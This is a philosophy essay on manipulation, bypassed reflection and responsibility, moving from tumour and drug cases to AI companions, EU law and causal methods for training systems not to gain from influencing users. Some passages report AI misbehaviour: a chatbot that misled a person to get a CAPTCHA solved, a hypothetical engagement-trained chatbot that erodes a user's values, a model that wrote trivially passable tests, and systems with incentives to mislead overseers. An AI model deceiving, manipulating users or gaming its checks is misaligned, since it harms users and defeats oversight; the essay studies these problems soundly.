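Brain disease provides clearer examples of bypassing, since the changes a tumour causes are not responses to reasons. *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a forty-year-old American man who began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation and ordered him into a treatment programme, which expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan revealed a large tumour pressing on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in controlling impulses. After surgeons removed it, he completed a treatment programme and returned home. Months later he began secretly collecting pornography again, and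 a scan showed that the tumour had grown back.

The man's behaviour stopped when the tumour was removed and returned when the tumour regrew, which is good evidence that it contributed to the behaviour. A single change after one operation would have been much weaker evidence, since people sometimes change for other reasons. But one case can't show how often such tumours have this effect, and doctors are more likely to publish striking cases than ordinary ones. The case also doesn't show that the man's values changed. He knew that what he was doing was wrong and took steps to hide it, but said that his desire for pleasure overrode his restraint.

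Larger studies have examined dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease. *Pathological Gambling Caused by Drugs Used to Treat Parkinson Disease* (Dodd et al., 2005) described eleven patients who became compulsive gamblers while taking these drugs. In seven, the gambling began within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose. In the other four, it began later but stopped when they came off the drug. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) examined 3,090 patients. Among those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one.

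Unlike a case report, this study can estimate how common the problem is. But it compared patients at one point in time and did not assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The cases in which patients stopped gambling when they stopped taking the drug support the view that the drug caused the gambling. Together, the two kinds of evidence are fairly convincing.

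Some reports involve deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a chosen part of the brain. Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after starting treatment and lost it whenever the stimulation stopped. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation. Without it, he was rational but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask which he preferred, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

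Philosophers have written a great deal about whether deep brain stimulation changes who a patient is. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble*, argued that much of this discussion relied on a small amount of clinical evidence. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* notes that this criticism is disputed, and uses stimulation only as an example of a real technology that could raise questions about bypassing. It is hard to establish how often stimulation changes personality, because Parkinson's disease can also affect personality and doctors often reduce a patient's medication after surgery. The reports show that unusual changes can occur, which is enough for a philosophical example, but they don't show what a typical patient should expect.

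### Whether Mele's condition excuses anyone real

The table shows how the four clauses of NFMR apply to the man with the tumour and to Hearst's first bank robbery, with De Marco's "bypassing" in place of manipulation. We assume, for the sake of argument, that the SLA did change Hearst's values.

| | Hearst | The man with the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Old values ruled out even wanting to do it** | Plausible, but Fort thought the SLA would have appealed to her | He denied any earlier attraction to children; impossible to check |
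| **2. Responsible for having such values** | Hard to check; she was only nineteen | Plausible |
| **3. Sudden, radical, unconsented change of values through bypassing** | Unconsented, but it took up to ten weeks, and bypassing is uncertain | No; the tumour bypassed his reflection but seems to have changed his urges, not his values |
| **4. Unable to do otherwise because of new values, or able only through them** | Doubtful, if her old values survived | No; his values still opposed what he did |
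| **Result of NFMR** | Uncertain | No verdict |

NFMR does not imply that either person is responsible, because it is not meant to cover every excuse. The man's difficulty in controlling himself may at least partly excuse him, and a structuralist can accept this because the impairment was present when he acted. He is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than like Sally. The same is true of many compulsive gamblers, who may hate what they are doing.

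These cases therefore do little to settle the dispute between the historical and structural views. A test would need someone who reflected calmly, had no impairment and wholeheartedly endorsed values she had acquired through a process that bypassed her reflection. Hearst may have been such a person in 1974, but the evidence about her state of mind comes mostly from tapes she made among her captors and testimony she gave while facing prison. In both situations, she had strong reasons to say what her listeners wanted to hear.

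### Conversion, parenthood and growing up

Other people change deeply without anyone arranging it, as when they convert to a religion or their priorities shift after a child is born. McKenna appeals to such changes in his reply to Pereboom, arguing that if we hold converts and new parents responsible, we should be less confident that manipulation excuses Plum.

Gradual changes in values can be as large as sudden ones. *Limiting Identity in Criminal Law* (2019) argues that ordinary growth, maturation and decline change people fundamentally. Hardly anyone thinks that a woman of fifty lacks responsibility for her actions because her values differ greatly from those she had at twenty.

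These comparisons are less of a problem for Mele, because new parents usually keep most of their old values, and few of them had values that ruled out even wanting to care for a child. A better test would be someone like Saul of Tarsus. According to the New Testament, he persecuted Christians until a vision on the road to Damascus turned him into the apostle Paul. Christians give him credit for what he did afterwards. He more clearly deserves it if he took the vision as evidence that he had been wrong, and so used his capacity to assess his values, than if the vision simply replaced them. Accounts of real conversions seldom include enough detail to tell which happened, so McKenna's examples weaken the case for excusing victims of manipulation but don't refute it.

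### Compulsory brain treatment

The closest real counterpart to Mele's scientists might be a government that altered offenders' brains to reform them. Some jurisdictions already allow drugs that reduce sexual offenders' sex drive. De Marco also considers drugs that might increase empathy and brain stimulation that might reduce aggression, and he asks what would follow if the state imposed such treatments without consent.

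He argues that the better such a treatment works, the more it threatens the offender's freedom. A treatment that changed people no more than bad digestion does would not threaten freedom, but it would not prevent crime either. The state would probably reserve compulsory treatment for people who had committed serious or repeated offences, and they are often the ones who would need to change most. It would also want the effects to last, so it would have a reason to stop offenders from undoing them, perhaps by giving further doses. But on De Marco's account, an offender who rejects his new attitudes does not act freely on them unless he has had a chance to remove them or learn to resist them. The state would therefore have an interest in denying him that chance.

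De Marco answers the objection that the freedom to commit murder is not worth protecting by saying that he is concerned about the offender's other actions. If a drug makes a cruel man kind, he may not be acting freely when he is later kind to people, just as Paul did not act freely when he borrowed money to pay for his daughter's education. An offender who changed just as much through education, or who consented to the drug, might be equally incapable of murder and still act freely when he is kind.

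This seems right if bypassing removes freedom in the way De Marco thinks, but the loss of freedom will vary a good deal between offenders. It will be small for a man who hates his violent impulses and is glad to lose them. The man with the tumour is an extreme example. The surgeons changed his desires without appealing to his reason, but he was their patient, and the operation helped him live by values he already had. It would be odd to think him less free afterwards. The loss is greatest for offenders who approved of their own cruelty, and they may also be the people the state most wants to change.

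De Marco treats the loss of freedom as one consideration among many, so he does not conclude that compulsory treatment is always wrong. He suggests that the state could offer therapy to help offenders assess their new attitudes and come to endorse them. This would reduce the conflict only if the therapy let offenders judge the attitudes for themselves, and a state that wanted their endorsement would be tempted to steer the therapy toward it.

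## Tests for whether an AI system's influence bypasses a user's reflection

A government that altered an offender's brain would plainly bypass his capacity to assess his values. It is harder to tell when an AI system does this to a user, because a chatbot influences her mostly through words, which can give her reasons but can also flatter her, frighten her or wear her down.

### Wronging a user and excusing her

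An AI system's influence may wrong the user, make her less responsible for what she then does, or both. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an AI fitness assistant that a company trained to maximise the time and attention users give it. A pop-up tells the user to keep working out so that she is "date ready", which plays on her worries about her body. Suppose she skips a friend's birthday dinner to exercise. The company has wronged her, but if she could easily have ignored the message, she is still to blame for letting her friend down, much as Carl is responsible for eating a snack after the subliminal message.

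The reverse is also possible. Nobody wronged Natalie, since an electromagnetic storm changed her values, but bypassing theorists excuse her.

An attempt to manipulate a user can also wrong her without changing her. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this "process harm", because even a failed attempt disrespects her ability to decide for herself. "Outcome harm" occurs when manipulation changes her beliefs or behaviour to her detriment. Even outcome harm does not settle whether she has an excuse, since people are often fully responsible for decisions that hurt them. A definition of AI manipulation may therefore be a good guide to what companies should not do but a poor guide to which users are less to blame.

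### Bypassing in definitions of AI manipulation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational capabilities, at least in paradigmatic cases. Rational persuasion instead appeals to those capabilities by giving reasons. An assistant might manipulate people by misrepresenting information or exploiting their biases, even if its developers don't intend it to. This could result from a badly specified training objective or a design meant to keep users engaged.

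A year earlier, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, had described four features that a definition might include:

- **Incentives:** influencing people in a certain way increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
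- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off, for example.

They did not settle on a single definition, and they mention bypassing mainly when they review other people's definitions. None of the four features is quite what historical compatibilists have in mind. A user might know that a chatbot is trying to make her care about something and still have no real chance to assess what she is coming to care about.

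Recent definitions of manipulation still commonly refer to bypassing. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation often works covertly or uses people's vulnerabilities to "bypass deliberative scrutiny". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead contrasts manipulation with honest, rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Mele's stories suggest that endorsement alone is a weak test, since the brainwashed Beth reflected on her new values and endorsed them wholeheartedly. The test therefore depends mostly on whether the endorsement is authentic, but bypassing theorists are themselves trying to explain what makes an endorsement authentic.

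### Klenk's objections

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that bypassing, which he takes to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, is a poor criterion of manipulation. It covers too much because, even when nobody is manipulating them, people usually accept what a credible source tells them without thinking it over, and they make many sensible choices with mental shortcuts, such as picking the option they recognise. It also misses some cases, since peer pressure and charm can be manipulative but do not seem to bypass a person's reason. Klenk also thinks the criterion is harder to apply than the rival idea that manipulation is hidden influence.

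The first two objections seriously weaken bypassing as a definition of manipulation, but they do much less to weaken its use in theories of responsibility. De Marco's definition doesn't require conscious deliberation. A patient who trusts her doctor without a second thought may still be relying on her judgment about whom to trust. More importantly, Mele and De Marco already accept that bypassing is common and often innocent, which is why they excuse people only when bypassing changes them significantly. The cases the criterion misses aren't a problem for them either, since a man who gives in to a charming salesman may be a victim of manipulation and still be responsible for buying the car.

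The complaint about applying the criterion is harder to answer, because a theory of responsibility also needs a way to tell whether a person's capacities were engaged.

Under Klenk's "indifference" criterion, an influence is manipulative if the influencer aims for it to be effective but did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. A system that recommends videos because they hold people's attention meets this criterion, even if nobody intended to trick anyone. To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing the system's actual output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

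This is a promising way to judge systems and their makers, although Klenk admits that it may count all generative AI as manipulative. It is less useful for judging whether a user's reflection was bypassed. A system optimized only for sales might show customers accurate product comparisons because those sell best. A customer who reads one and weighs it carefully has used her own judgment, regardless of why the system showed it to her.

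### What European law and company documents prohibit

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, which work without a person's being aware of them, as well as techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. Two days later came the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding. The Commission lists four conditions, all of which must be true:

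1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
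4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the techniques, the behaviour and the harm.

In explaining the second condition, the Commission says that subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, bypass a person's "rational defences". The prohibition also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. It applies even if no human intends the manipulation, since a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data.

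The condition about harm makes the prohibition much narrower than the philosophers' idea of bypassing. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which is lawful under Article 5 because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. A bypassing theorist would still say that the techniques bypassed the users' reflection, just as the scientists bypassed Paul's when they made him a better father. The Commission applies the same condition to companion apps, so an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour could fall under the prohibition, but one whose human-like design merely makes it more engaging does not if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment.

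The Act also refers to people's behaviour rather than their values. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, objected to this in an earlier draft because a system might distort what someone prefers now and affect her behaviour only much later, when the connection would be easy to miss. They proposed adding preferences to the prohibition, but the final text still mentions only behaviour. The Commission's guidelines go a little further by including unnoticed effects on people's "value- and opinion-formation". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this criterion highly subjective and likely to be difficult to apply.

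OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". In a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI writes that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states more generally that the company's model, Claude, should be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Aims this general don't specify how to check whether a particular user's decision was her own.

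### Six checks

The philosophers' conditions suggest what such a check would have to look for, and the table turns them into six questions about a user and an AI system. These questions have not been validated. Before relying on them, researchers would need to find out whether different raters give the same answers and where to set the thresholds.

| Question | What a researcher could observe | How this could mislead |
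|---|---|---|
| **Did one of her values change?** | How drawn she is to something, and how good she thinks it is, before and after; the same for similar people who did not use the system | People change anyway, and those who seek out a chatbot may already be changing |
| **Is the change central?** | What she would give up for the new value, and how many of her choices it affects | A passing enthusiasm can look central for a few weeks |
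| **Could she assess it before acting?** | The time she had, whether messages hurried her, and whether she heard other opinions | Time to think is not always a fair opportunity |
| **Did she assess it by standards older than the exposure?** | A record of her earlier priorities, compared with how she now defends the new value | She may find an old value that fits only afterwards |
| **Can she drop it once she knows how it arose?** | The strength of the value some weeks after someone tells her | She may keep it for good reasons |
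| **Did she consent?** | What she agreed to, and whether she could explain it | Agreeing to use a product is not agreeing to new values |

The first two questions are about the size of the change. If none of her values changed, the influence gave her no new value that could excuse what she does. The two questions about assessment address bypassing most directly, and the last two concern whether bypassing would excuse her.

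Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's initial state is a bad baseline for measuring a system's influence, because people change without any manipulation and many changes are for the better. Asking users whether a system changed them is also risky, since people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Akbulut and colleagues used a better design, in which participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, either talked to an AI model or read information cards, and then rated the belief again and made small real commitments. But opinions about public policy, finance or health are usually more superficial than values, and a single conversation is much shorter than most people's relationship with a companion chatbot.

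Reading the transcripts can't replace this sort of measurement. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Transcripts are more useful for judging whether a user had a chance to reflect. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for detecting manipulation in conversations with AI models, includes a rule for identifying "false urgency", which deprives the user of time to think and check. A rater could apply this rule to the messages a user received just before she acted. But a message can meet this rule even if a sensible user ignores it.

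The question about older standards is probably the hardest to answer. Most people have so many values that at least one will support almost any new value, as Paul's old concern for his own happiness might have supported his. A researcher would therefore have to record the user's priorities in advance and ask people who don't know the user's history whether those priorities really favour the new value.

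Whether she can drop the value is a fact about her present psychology, so a structuralist could ask this question too. Being unable to drop it is not enough to excuse her, because Pat could not quickly stop being a devoted father either, and nobody excuses him on that ground. A fair test would compare the new value with an equally strong one that she acquired in the ordinary way.

Consent is easiest to establish when the user knows what she will get. The Commission does not regard a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language as manipulative if it is transparent and people freely choose to use it. It is harder to consent to a change in one's values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses "transformative" choices, such as becoming a parent, which give a person knowledge she could not have had beforehand and change what she wants. Someone who lets a chatbot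 reshape her priorities may be in a similar position.

### A companion chatbot in two versions

Suppose a nurse called Nora has promised to look after her brother's children while he recovers from an operation. Her family has always mattered to her more than almost anything else. She starts spending her evenings with a companion chatbot. Ten weeks later, she cares much more about her independence and sees family duties as a trap. She tells her brother that she won't be coming.

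In the version that passes, Nora asks the chatbot to help her work out whether she does too much for other people. It gives considerations on both sides and suggests that she talk to a friend who knows the family. She realises that she has always believed in sharing burdens fairly, and that her brother has never helped her. She thinks about it for two weeks before she calls him. When a researcher later goes through the transcripts with her, she notices that one of the arguments was weak and softens her view.

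In the version that fails, the company has trained the chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it. Nora has agreed only to the terms of an app for lonely people. The chatbot's replies are warm when she cancels plans and flat when she mentions her brother, because this pattern keeps users like her online. The replies give her hardly any reasons. On the evening her brother calls to confirm, the chatbot warns her that if she gives in tonight she will never be free, and she refuses within the hour. She can defend the refusal only by appealing to the independence she has recently come to value. When she learns how the replies worked, she is angry, but her family still feels like a trap.

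A central value has changed in both versions, so the size of the change can't explain the difference between them. In the first version, the influence went through Nora's own judgment. If it was wrong to break her promise, she is fully to blame. In the second, the company has clearly wronged her, and a bypassing theorist has good grounds to say she is less responsible. But this doesn't excuse her completely, since she went to work every day and could have talked to anyone there about her brother. Talbert would presumably blame her equally in both versions, because she shows her brother the same lack of concern.

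Most real conversations probably fall somewhere between these versions. A single reply can contain a sound argument and also flatter the user for agreeing with it, and then even she may be unable to tell which persuaded her.

### When values change slowly

NFMR, even in the version that fails, does not apply to Nora because it covers only people whose values changed suddenly and very recently, and hers changed over ten weeks. This is the biggest mismatch between Mele's condition and the influence of chatbots, which may consist of thousands of small effects. The same difficulty arose with Patricia Hearst.

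If suddenness matters only because it leaves the victim no opportunity to assess and resist the new values, a bypassing theorist can respond by dropping it and asking directly whether the victim had that opportunity. Nora then has less of an excuse than Paul, because she had ten weeks to notice what was happening and he had a morning.

But a slow change can also be harder to notice. Each evening Nora judges a small shift in her outlook by standards that earlier conversations have already shifted. Every step may seem reasonable by the previous week's standards, although the final result would have appalled her at the start. A researcher should therefore compare her new values with her original priorities, not just with last week's.

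Drift of this kind cannot excuse people by itself, since it happens to everyone who grows older. The pattern of warmth and coldness in the replies drove Nora's drift, whereas people who grow older mostly change by learning from experience and from each other. This difference is one of degree, because friends also reward us with warmth when we agree with them.

The closest philosophical parallel is the version of Plum who receives weak signals throughout his life. Bypassing theorists can excuse him only if the signals come too quickly for him to deal with. A chatbot available at any hour could come close to this for a user who talks to it all evening and has few other people to talk to. Carroll and colleagues add that a system has more opportunities to manipulate if its training rewards effects over a long period. A recommender system might make someone addicted through many recommendations,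 though it could not do so with one.

*Self++* (2026) describes another way slow influence could resemble bypassing. If a system that supports a person's decisions never reduces its help, she in effect hands the system her deliberation, and in time this becomes "indistinguishable from bypassing it". This seems too strong as a claim about responsibility. The user herself hands over the decision, so she can be indirectly responsible for the results, like Van, who chose to get drunk. Still, a capacity to reflect gives her little protection if she has stopped using it.

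### A manipulator or a storm

If an AI system has no intentions, it may seem more like Natalie's storm than like Sally's psychologists. For a bypassing theorist, this makes no difference to the user's responsibility, because both can change a person without engaging her reflection. But it matters a great deal on manipulator-focused views such as Waller's, which holds that a person's responsibility is reduced only if someone else effectively intended her action.

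Some AI systems have intentions in the behavioural sense that Carroll and colleagues propose, which implies nothing about consciousness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that a chatbot needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It reasoned that revealing that it was a bot might prevent it from succeeding, and then misled the person. Unlike a storm, a chatbot can mislead someone in pursuit of a goal, and if its first message has no effect, it can adjust later ones until the user responds.

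This still does not give Nora much of an excuse on manipulator-focused views. Her chatbot's training rewarded the time she spent talking to it, and her broken promise was a by-product. If anyone or anything aimed at an outcome, it was keeping her online. Her case is like the one in which the psychologists want Sally to kill George but she kills Henry instead, and Waller does not excuse Sally there. Deery and Nahmias would probably agree. The chatbot would have kept Nora talking in a wide range of circumstances, so it may be the main source of her late nights. But if her brother had needed her in the second week, she would have gone, and nothing in the system would have worked to prevent it.

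If an AI system's influence reduces a user's responsibility for an action like Nora's, it is therefore more likely to do so through bypassing than through another agent's control. Who has wronged her is a separate question. Nobody could have prevented the storm, but a company decided what to train the chatbot for and could have tested how it affects people before selling it. The Commission expects companies to guard against manipulative effects that they did not intend but could reasonably have foreseen.

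## Causal graphs that separate influence through reflection from influence around it

When a chatbot's replies mix arguments with flattery, a researcher who studies many users can use a causal graph to divide their influence into parts. A causal graph is a diagram of things that can vary, with arrows from each one to those it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop, so nothing can be one of its own causes.

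### One message and two paths

Suppose a companion app sends some of its users a message, M, in praise of independence. Let R mean that a user thinks the question over and concludes that independence deserves more weight in her life, and let V mean that she comes to prize her independence over the following month. One arrow runs from M to R, because the message may prompt her to think, and another runs from R to V, because her conclusion may change what she values. A third arrow runs directly from M to V and represents any effect the message has without her reflection, for example through its warm tone.

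The chance of R is 0.1 without the message and 0.4 with it. The table gives the chance of V.

| | Without R | With R |
|---|---|---|
| **No message** | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Message** | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Without the message, the overall chance of V is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. With it, the chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60. The total effect of the message is therefore 0.35.

The message's influence around reflection is the change in users' chance of V when they get the message but their reflection turns out as it would have without it. Their chance is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is 0.20 above the starting level. Its influence through reflection is the change when users get no message but reflect as they would have if they had received it. Their chance is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, an increase of 0.15 from the starting level.

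These are path-specific effects, the parts of a cause's effect that travel along chosen arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to define them in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A researcher can isolate the direct effect by holding R constant, but she can't isolate the effect through R by holding any variable constant. Pearl instead imagined R taking the value it would have had if the cause had been different.

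The two parts add up to 0.35 because the message raises the chance of V by 0.2 whether or not the user reaches the conclusion. If flattery worked better on people who had already convinced themselves, part of the effect would depend on both paths and could not be attributed to either alone.

These figures are averages. Out of 100 users who get the message, 60 come to prize their independence. If the message puts nobody off, about 25 of those 60 would have done so without it. We can't tell from the figures whether Nora is one of the 25, which limits their use because responsibility has to be judged person by person. They can still be evidence about her, just as the rate of compulsive gambling among people on a drug is evidence about one patient.

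### When the message also changes her standards

The message may also affect S, the standards by which the user reflects, such as how much weight she gives to family duties. The graph then needs an arrow from M to S and one from S to R. Suppose the chance of R would be only 0.2 if she received the message but kept her old standards. Judging the message by her old standards then raises the chance of R from 0.1 to 0.2, and the change in her standards raises it from 0.2 to 0.4.

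Reaching the conclusion raises the chance of V by 0.5. The 0.15 effect through reflection therefore splits into 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 through old standards and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 through altered ones. Only a seventh of the total effect came from the user judging the message by standards the message had not changed.

This graph represents Paul's problem. The scientists gave him a devoted father's standards, so when he reviewed his new values the next morning, he judged them by those standards and approved. If we asked only whether he reflected and approved, we would miss the scientists' influence on his reflection.

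Paul's values changed overnight and he reflected on them afterwards, so the arrow has to run from his new values to his reflection. His reflection may help explain why he kept the values, but it can't explain how he got them. To show influence in both directions without a loop, the graph needs separate nodes for his values on waking and his values that evening.

A graph of Nora's ten weeks with the chatbot would need many more nodes, because her standards drifted from one evening to the next. The right comparison is with the standards she would have had without the chatbot. These may differ a little from the ones she started with, since people's standards also change for other reasons.

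The order in which we imagine the changes can affect how we divide the credit. Suppose the new standards would make no difference to a user who never read the message's arguments. If we imagine changing her standards first and adding the arguments second, we credit the whole 0.15 to the arguments, even though 0.10 of it depends on both. For judging responsibility, it seems best to count this 0.10 with the altered standards, because the arguments would not have produced it without them.

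### Estimating the paths from data

In a real study, the researcher has to estimate these probabilities. She can find the total effect by sending the message to randomly chosen users, but she can't randomly assign who reflects. If people with free evenings both reflect more and change their values more easily, she may mistake an effect of free time for an effect of reflection. She has to measure everything that affects both R and V, or make some assumption about what she hasn't measured.

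She also has to make an assumption about people who get the message but reflect as if they hadn't, because no experiment can put the same person in both situations. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a standard solution, which is to assume that certain variables are independent across the imagined situations. This assumption may be reasonable, but no experiment can check it directly.

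The effect through reflection is harder to isolate if standards (S) also affect values (V) directly. A user who has come to care less about family duties might drift towards independence without considering whether she should. We would then have to suppose that her standards responded to the message when they affected her reflection but not when they affected her values directly. Statisticians call a variable like S a "recanting witness" because of this inconsistency. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, we can estimate a path-specific effect only if each arrow leaving the cause has a single setting, with the message either present or absent.

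For questions about bypassing, a fairly good way around this is to count everything that passes through the altered standards as one effect, without splitting it in two. We lose little, because neither part comes from the user judging by her old standards.

Recent statistical work reduces some of the other demands. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) offers four strategies for identifying path-specific effects despite recanting witnesses and unmeasured common causes. Such methods use measured variables as stand-ins for unmeasured ones. For example, how often a user messages her friends might stand in for loneliness. But the researcher has to assume that the stand-ins are good enough, and that assumption may be no easier to justify for something as vague as a person's standards.

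### Training a system to gain nothing from a path

Path-specific effects can also guide the design of an AI system. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the problem that a recommender system can score well by making its users' tastes more predictable. A reward for giving people the right tastes would be hard to write, and many would object to a company trying. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

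Their method is to reward the system as if the delicate part had developed under some default action, whatever the system actually did to it. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

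The agent therefore has no reason to push a person into a particular state or to keep them out of it. A chatbot trained this way would gain nothing from changing Nora's values or from warning her that they were changing.

Farquhar and his co-authors treat users' preferences as delicate in general, which removes the reward for changing them with good arguments as well as with flattery. A bypassing theorist might want to forbid only some of the paths. Suppose the app's developers want users to prize their independence, and a second message contains only a plain argument. It raises the chance of R from 0.1 to 0.3, does not change the user's standards and has no direct effect on V. Its total effect on V is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The table shows the reward for each message.

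| Effect that the training rewards | Original message | Plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Every path** | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **Only paths through reflection** | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Only reflection by old standards** | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The system comes to prefer the plain argument only when the direct path is forbidden and the training also stops rewarding changes to the standards. If only the direct path is forbidden, the original message still gets a higher reward because it changes the standards.

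To calculate such rewards, developers need a correct causal graph, a default action, a forecast of what would have happened under that default, and a way to observe users' states of mind. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments cannot identify the effects once they extend over more than one step. Developers can calculate these effects in a simulation, but for Nora this would require a simulated user who changes her mind much as a real one would.

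Removing the incentive to change people also doesn't prevent the system from changing them. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this change without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically when they face many conflicting influences, though this is less reassuring for someone who spends every evening with one chatbot.

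### Later proposals

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that path-specific objectives ignore what users want their preferences to be. Someone might be glad that an app gave her a taste for opera. The paper concludes that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning such higher-order preferences. This is a fair objection to treating every change alike. But Beth welcomed her new values after the brainwashing, so the system would have to use the preferences users had, or would have had, without its influence.

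The same objection applies to a rival method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which penalises a system for moving users' preferences outside a range of "safe shifts", such as those that would have happened without the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. All eight either tend to allow undesirable influence or are too cautious, so there may be no simple solution.

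A more recent training method, MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, but never for what actually happens later, so the system does not gain from long plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use a causal graph to prove that this removes the incentive to control later events. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and MONA did not.

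This could help with slow influence like the chatbot's on Nora. The chatbot would get no reward next week for a cold reply tonight that left her lonelier and so more talkative. But MONA doesn't stop a system from flattering her in a single reply if the overseer approves, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. When the researchers based the overseer's approval on simulated outcomes, multi-step cheating returned.

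Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose removing rewards for consequences altogether. They would train a system on a fixed dataset to estimate how likely statements are to be true, so that the effects of its answers on the world never influence its training. They call this "consequence-invariance" and define it formally. Roughly, if we swap possible futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely given the past, its answers must swap in the same way. The system then has no preference for one of those futures over another.

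Such a system would gain nothing from changing Nora's values by any path, so its developers wouldn't need to distinguish influence through reflection from influence around it. So far, though, it is only a set of requirements and a mathematical argument. The guarantee also covers only goals that might arise within the predictor, so it wouldn't apply to a companion chatbot that someone built around the predictor and gave its own goals. Even an honest answer can also change what a person values.

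### When the manipulator is the source of the action

Deery and Nahmias also use causal models to argue that Diana, not Ernie, is the source of Ernie's actions. On their account, X causes Y if changing X, without changing anything else that normally affects Y, would reliably change Y. They then compare causes by what Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call reliability and stability.

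*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, by De Marco and Cyr, illustrates both reliability and stability. An expert darts player's choice of target is a reliable cause of where her dart lands, because a different choice would have sent it somewhere else. A beginner's choice is much less reliable. When no medical help is nearby, a shot to the heart and a shot to the leg may both kill someone, but the shot to the heart is a more stable cause of death because fewer changes in the circumstances would have saved him. To be the source of an action, a cause must be more reliable and more stable than its rivals, as Deery and Nahmias think Diana's decision is.

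The two measures can conflict. Tierney and Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, since he chooses the day and the method, and different choices would have led to a different killing. The boss's decision is more stable. Neither decision ranks higher on both measures, so the definition doesn't pick out a single source. Giving priority to stability makes the boss, and not the assassin, the source of the murder, which seems wrong. But if reliability takes priority, it is no longer clear that Diana is the source of what Ernie does. De Marco and Cyr point out that even Sally's case has this structure, because the psychologists may want only that she kill her neighbour, while she decides when and how.

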